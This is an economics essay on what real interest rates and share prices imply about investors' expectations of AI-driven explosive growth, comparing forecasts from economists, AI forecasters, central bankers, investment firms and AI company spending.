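A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion post by Chow and colleagues, argued that share prices might seem a better guide than bond yields if share traders think about AI and bond traders don't. Fund managers earn money by working out which companies will do well, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance that the world ends is 1 or 10 per cent.

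The trouble is that growth affects share prices in two opposite ways. Future profits are larger, but investors also discount them at a higher rate. With D for this year's dividend, g for its permanent growth rate and ς for the risk premium, the share valuation used earlier is

P = D / (r + ς − g).

Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption. The Ramsey rule then gives r = ρ + θg, and the price becomes

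P = D / (ρ + ς + (θ − 1)g).

The version in the forum comments omits ς and reverses the sign of the growth term. With θ = 1, growth cancels out of the formula, so share prices don't respond to it. The table gives the price as a multiple of this year's dividend, with ρ at 1 per cent and a risk premium of 3 percentage points. I calculated these figures using a linear approximation.

| Growth | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
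|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| 5% | 67 | 25 | 11 |
| 30% | No finite price | 25 | 3 |

With θ = 2, news of a permanent boom would cut share prices by more than four fifths. A rise in the stock market could therefore mean that investors expect faster growth, slower growth or neither, depending on the value of θ, which economists still dispute. The safe rate, by contrast, rises with growth in all three columns.

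Chow and colleagues add that shares are worthless after an extinction, so high share prices cannot be a sign that investors fear one, and that the companies that build transformative AI may be private, may not exist yet or may compete their profits away. Similarly, when a reader tried to persuade a friend in private equity that OpenAI was cheap at 30 billion dollars, the friend didn't dispute the forecasts of fast progress but doubted that OpenAI would be the company to profit from them. By March 2026 investors valued it at 852 billion, according to Reuters. They had become more optimistic about OpenAI's profits, but they need not have expected explosive growth, because a company worth that much could prosper in a world economy growing at 3 per cent.

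### What a yield of 2 to 3 per cent rules out

Converting a bond yield into a probability requires knowing the normal yield, which is what the yield would be without any prospect of transformative AI. If a boom or extinction would make the bond worthless and nothing else has changed, inverting the ceiling formula gives the probability of such an event within thirty years as p = 1 − e^(−30 × gap), where the gap is the actual yield minus the normal yield (own arithmetic).

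| Normal thirty-year yield | Chance if the actual yield is 2% | Chance if the actual yield is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 59% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 0% | 26% |

Nobody can observe the normal yield, and estimates of it differ by more than the gap. Rachel's neutral rate of 0.6 per cent for 2025 plus a term premium of 0.4 points gives a normal yield of 1 per cent. The yield of 3.28 per cent in December 2026 would imply a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth. With Yardeni's neutral rate of 2.25 to 2.50 per cent and the same premium, the chance would be 11 to 17 per cent (own arithmetic). Yardeni's estimate may already include some effect of AI, and government borrowing could account for the whole gap under either estimate.

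The true chance could also be higher than these numbers, since a boom that starts just before the bond matures barely affects its price. One commenter on the January 2023 post concluded that low safe rates alone cannot set any upper limit below 100 per cent on the chance investors give to explosive growth, because investors might also fear a collapse or expect new goods to keep money valuable. The new-goods objection weakens the inference from low rates to a low chance of explosive growth without invalidating it, as a commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argued.

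Even short timelines are harder to rule out than the post suggested. The post gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 and assumed that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards, which makes its arrival almost certain within thirty years. If AI instead has a 50 per cent chance of causing a boom within ten years and no chance after that, the thirty-year yield rises by at most 2.3 percentage points. A yield of 3.28 per cent would be compatible with this forecast if the normal yield were 1 per cent.

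Ten-year bonds provide a stricter test. If the boom is equally likely to start at any time in the decade and raises the safe rate by 29 points, a 50 per cent chance of it adds about 4.1 points to the ten-year yield. The actual yield is 2.91 per cent, so the normal yield would have to be −1.2 per cent, which is hard to believe when the government is borrowing heavily. A 20 per cent chance adds only 1.4 points and implies a normal yield of 1.5 per cent, which is plausible (own arithmetic). Real yields of 2 to 3 per cent are therefore strong evidence that most bondholders put their chance of sharing in explosive growth within ten years below 50 per cent, but they are compatible with a 20 per cent chance.

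## Why economists, investors and AI forecasters expect different rates

Some AI forecasters give odds of explosive growth that are hard to reconcile with current bond yields. Most economists think such growth is much less likely. Forecasts of interest rates look further apart than they are because some describe rates during a boom, while others average over many possible futures, most of them without a boom.

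### Forecasts of growth

AI forecasters who expect explosive growth usually publish growth rates and dates, which economists then convert into interest rates. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of this decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The double-digit interest rates come from putting such growth into the Ramsey rule, whereas the rise of about 3 percentage points that Chow and colleagues reported is an average over Cotra's probabilities.

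Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth first with all things considered, and then under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching their cost and reliability, and completes years of research within months or days.

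The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045 to 2049. The range runs from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | All outcomes | Rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario | Chance of the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% | 14% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% | 5 to 20% (middle half of answers) |
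| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% | 13% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% | 18% |

The median economist thus expects growth to rise by one percentage point if machines outperform people at most tasks. Korinek and Suh's model, in which machines can do every task, gives a growth rate of 18 per cent. The scenarios differ, since "most tasks" leaves room for bottlenecks and the survey told respondents that adoption could lag behind capability. Economists also cited ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the slow effects of earlier technologies to explain their forecasts.

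The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues instead found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The median forecasts show why. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, an economist who raises its probability from 7 to 20 per cent raises expected growth by 0.13 points (own arithmetic).

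The survey had no question about interest rates. With θ = 1, a boom of this size would add one percentage point to the safe rate in the rapid scenario and about 0.14 points on average over all outcomes. The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5 per cent has a larger effect than this average, because it is half a point above the typical medium-term forecast of government agencies and private forecasters.

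Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted for the survey completed it, and the final sample included just two economists from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The medians also don't reflect the respondents who expect a huge boom. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent, the cap the researchers applied when combining the answers. But a few such forecasts would hardly change a bond yield. If one economist in ten expected 30 per cent growth in the rapid scenario, the group's average probability of explosive growth would be 1.4 per cent, which adds at most 0.05 percentage points to a thirty-year yield (own arithmetic).

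### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' investments also show what they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines how much more productive AI would have to become for the largest technology companies' spending to pay off. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

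They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the 155 billion in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned equipment worth 620 billion. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by b, companies must raise their capital to 620b billion and then replace a quarter of it each year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, this costs

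620 × (1.75b − 0.75) billion dollars.

Actual and projected spending totals 2,452 billion, so b is about 2.7. The AI sector starts at only about 3 per cent of the economy, so this jump adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than Acemoglu's estimate that AI raises total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 per cent in ten years.

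The larger booms in the paper come from further assumptions. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because the spending data imply it.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Total addition to GDP | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
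| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Some executives predict faster growth than any of these. In May 2026 Elon Musk said the economy would probably double in five or six years, which requires growth of 12 to 15 per cent a year (own arithmetic).

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of another jump from share prices. The dividend yield on the S&P 500 is about 1 per cent, so if investors require a real return of 8 per cent, dividends must grow by about 7 per cent a year on average. A jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7 would produce that growth if its probability were about 4 per cent a year.

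This step depends heavily on its assumptions. The required return includes a premium of 5 points over the safe rate, but the paper's model gives at most 3.5 points at its preferred level of risk aversion. Using 3.5 would lower the implied growth to about 5 per cent and the yearly jump probability to 3 per cent. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out. If net buybacks returned another 1.5 per cent a year, the implied growth would fall from 7 per cent to about 5.5 (own arithmetic).

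With θ at 1 and risk aversion at 3, AI raises the safe rate only slightly, from 3.6 per cent to between 3.8 and 4.2 per cent. In the limit where AI makes up the entire economy, the safe rate is also 4.2 per cent, while the premium on shares rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In that limit, each jump raises consumption by 93 per cent at once, so a 4 per cent yearly chance of a jump adds 3.7 points to expected growth. With risk aversion of 1, a certain extra 3.7 per cent of growth every year would raise the safe rate by 3.7 points, but the chance of a jump raises it by only 2. In 96 years out of 100 there is no jump, and the bond keeps its full value. In the other four, a dollar is worth about half as much to people who have become nearly twice as rich, so the average loss is 2 per cent. With risk aversion of 3, the rise shrinks to 0.5 points because households give more weight to the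 years without a jump (own arithmetic from the paper's formula).

The result applies to the years after 2030. The same formula gives a larger effect when there is a 50 per cent chance of another jump within the year. With AI at 8 per cent of output, the one-year safe rate would then be about 2.5 points higher. Two such years would add half a point to a ten-year yield (own arithmetic).

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies may be wrong, either because each is investing as though it will win most of the market or because managers are as overoptimistic as those who laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. In either case, the spending would reflect managers' hopes, and a fall in investment would reduce growth instead of raising it. They also note that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could hide 20 to 40 basis points of any rise in the safe rate.

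### Why central bankers argue over tenths of a point

Federal Reserve officials have made opposite claims about how AI will affect interest rates, partly because they mean different rates. In February 2026, Fed governor Michael Barr said the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lowering the policy rate, according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). National Mortgage News reported that he expects businesses to invest more and people to save less, both of which would raise the neutral rate.

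Other Fed officials took a similar position. Vice-chair Philip Jefferson said that lasting increases in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate "at least temporarily" (Heltman, *Fed’s Jefferson wary of inflationary pressure from AI*). Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, had made the same point more tentatively in December 2025 (CNN, 2026).

Kevin Warsh argued for lower rates before he became Fed chair. In a late 2025 newspaper article, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem explained the theory behind this view. Faster productivity growth lets the economy supply more, which holds down inflation and allows the central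 bank to cut rates. Musalem did not want to act on this theory while inflation was above target and the productivity gains were still only hoped for.

Warsh and Barr could both be right. Suppose AI raises the neutral real rate by half a percentage point and also lowers inflation by half a point. Under a common rule of thumb, central banks change the policy rate one for one with the neutral rate and by 1.5 points for each one-point change in inflation. The policy rate would then fall by a quarter of a point (0.5 − 0.75), while the real policy rate would rise by a quarter of a point (own arithmetic).

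A productivity boom's effect on inflation depends on whether people expect it. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed compared 1995, when few people had noticed that productivity was surging, with 1999, when the surge was widely celebrated. He thinks a surprise boom leaves room for lower rates because supply grows before people adjust their spending. If people already expect the boom, they spend more before the extra goods exist, and the central bank may have to raise rates.

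Stephen Miran, another Fed governor, also argued for much lower rates, but not because of AI. In September 2025 he put the real neutral rate near zero, according to Axios' *Fed governor Miran* (2025). MNI's *Miran Argues Fed Rates Too Restrictive By 200 BPS* lists the causes he gave: lower immigration (nearly 0.4 percentage points), tariff revenue (0.5), loans pledged by East Asian countries (0.2) and growth from tax policy (0.5). Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth would raise the rate instead, so he presumably counted the extra tax revenue and not the extra consumption. He also said that AI investment could raise the neutral rate, according to the broker TMGM's *Fed's Miran*.

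At his first press conference as chair, on 17 June 2026, Warsh signalled that rates might have to rise further, The National reported, after inflation reached 4.2 per cent in May. A central bank facing inflation that high would probably tighten whatever it believed about productivity in the 2030s, so this does not show that he has changed his mind about AI.

All these arguments concern small changes because the officials have ordinary productivity gains in mind. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) cited an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The upper figure would match the effect of information technology in the late 1990s. If consumption growth rose by the same amount and θ were 1, the neutral rate would rise by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

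Barr also described a "jobless boom" in which AI agents replace many professionals and much of the population cannot find work. He thought that research so far fitted a gradual scenario better, and he gave no growth rate or probability for the boom. The Fed usually changes its policy rate by a quarter of a point at a time and can reverse the change within months, so it has little reason to set rates today for a boom that might start in 2035.

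### Investment firms

Investment firms also disagree by tenths of a point, but they forecast further ahead. PIMCO expects lower neutral rates in the near to medium term, because households that fear for their jobs will save more and because faster growth would make government debt safer. It also accepts that AI may raise growth in the long run.

PIMCO measured how the real forward rate for years six to ten moved on 43 days when companies released new AI models. The rate rose by about one percentage point in total after January 2023, but fell by about one point on the release days alone. PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium. If the same holds for the forward rate, lower expected short-term rates account for about half a point of its fall (own arithmetic). That is more than the 0.28 points Christensen and Rudebusch found, but PIMCO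 used more releases and a simpler method.

Other firms expect higher real rates. In May 2026 Barclays said that rising productivity and heavy investment pointed to a higher neutral real rate, according to Reuters. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, reasoned that a successful AI boom would increase investment relative to saving, and warned investors not to expect the very low real rates of the 2010s to return. In *Proof Pending* (2026), AllianceBernstein interprets the high yields on long-term bonds as a sign that investors already expect AI to support faster growth, but doubts that the gains will be large.

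Much of this disagreement is about wages. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard found that estimates of the neutral rate have moved closely with workers' share of national income. He concluded that unless this share recovers, the talk of permanently higher bond yields is probably wrong. Barclays expects the share to stay under pressure, especially if robots spread, but still forecasts a higher neutral rate. PIMCO treats a falling wage share as a reason for more saving, but in the retirement model described earlier, where workers save out of their wages, it would reduce saving and raise the rate.

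None of these firms forecasts growth near 30 per cent. In a Bank of America poll that month, more than 60 per cent of asset managers expected the thirty-year Treasury yield to exceed 6 per cent within a year. With inflation at 2.5 per cent, a 6 per cent yield is a real yield of 3.5 per cent, only 0.2 percentage points above the TIPS yield of 2 December (own arithmetic).

### The same bond under each forecast

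The table applies the bond-pricing formula from the section on risk to each forecast, and shows how much the forecast would add to a thirty-year real yield at the end of 2026. The yield figures are the writer's own calculations. In these calculations, normal growth is 2 per cent, and the boom, if it comes, starts on the given date and lasts until the bond matures. Rates rise by θ times the extra growth, except in the last column, where bondholders do not share in the boom and the safe rate falls by 2 percentage points, roughly as in Maresca's 2026 model.

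| Forecast | Boom certain, θ = 1 | Weighted by its chance, θ = 1 | Weighted by its chance, θ = 2 | Weighted by its chance, bondholders miss the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: 3.5% growth, 14% chance, end of 2030 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Superforecasters: 4% growth, 13% chance, end of 2030 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| AI experts: 5.3% growth, 20% chance, end of 2030 | 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
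| Cotra's timeline: 30% growth, 45% chance, end of 2043 | 12.1 | 1.92 | 1.99 | −0.42 |
| Aschenbrenner's date: 30% growth, 50% chance, end of 2030 | 24.3 | 2.31 | 2.31 | −0.98 |

The 20 per cent for AI experts is the 75th percentile of their answers. The 50 per cent in the last row is an assumption to show the effect of an early date. Central bankers and investment firms have no row because they did not give a growth rate, a probability and a date together. The productivity estimate that Barr cited would add 0.1 to 0.3 points with θ = 1, if the gain lasted ten years. The three scenarios of Wachter and Wachter would together add about 0.7 points, if consumption rose as much as output and none of the gain had arrived yet.

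**Conditional and average forecasts.** The largest differences in the table are between the first two columns of numbers. Someone who gives Aschenbrenner's date a 50% chance could expect AI to raise the thirty-year yield by 24 points if the boom comes, and by 2.3 points on average given what is known today. Comparing AI forecasters' conditional rates with economists' average forecasts therefore exaggerates the disagreement about tenfold.

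The weighted columns still reflect real disagreement about how fast growth would be and how likely a boom is. Raising growth in the economists' row from 3.5 to 30 per cent, with the chance held at 14 per cent, lifts the effect from 0.15 to 0.50 percentage points. Raising the chance to 50 per cent, with growth held at 3.5 per cent, lifts it to 0.59. Changing both lifts it to 2.31, a much larger increase than the two separate increases added together. An economist would therefore have to accept both a very fast boom and a high chance of it to expect yields close to the AI forecasters'.

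A 50 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth adds about the same amount to the thirty-year yield whether the boom would start at the end of 2030 (2.3 percentage points) or the end of 2043 (2.2 points). The ten-year yield rises by 5.2 points in the first case and not at all in the second.

The forecast dates vary even within one forecasting site. Wachter and Wachter, writing about March 2026, put the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence at about 2028. In July, the site listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system but October 2032 for a fully general one. Neither date is a forecast of when growth would speed up, which could take years longer if companies adopt the technology slowly or have to build power stations first.

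Doubling θ from 1 to 2 hardly changes the yields implied by AI forecasters' beliefs, as in the earlier example of a boom. The effect is proportionally larger for the economists' smaller boom, but it is only a tenth of a percentage point.

The expected interest rate depends heavily on who shares in the boom. With θ = 1, replacing the economists' growth forecast with Cotra's raises the yield by about 1.8 percentage points. Keeping Cotra's forecast but assuming that bondholders miss the boom lowers the yield by 2.3 points. Disagreement about whether bondholders share in the boom can therefore explain a larger gap in expected rates than disagreement about growth, but only between people who already think explosive growth is likely.

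The last column is hard to believe for a boom that lasts decades, for the reasons given in the section on owners and workers. But yields can stay low even if investors are unsure of it. Someone who accepts Cotra's forecast and thinks the two theories are equally likely should expect the thirty-year yield to rise by about 0.55 points. This is less than the 0.75 average of the two columns because the bond is worth far more in the futures where bondholders miss the boom, so those futures count for more in its price (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, someone who expects explosive growth but is unsure about the theory would forecast yields closer to the economists' than to those Cotra's timeline gives with θ = 1.
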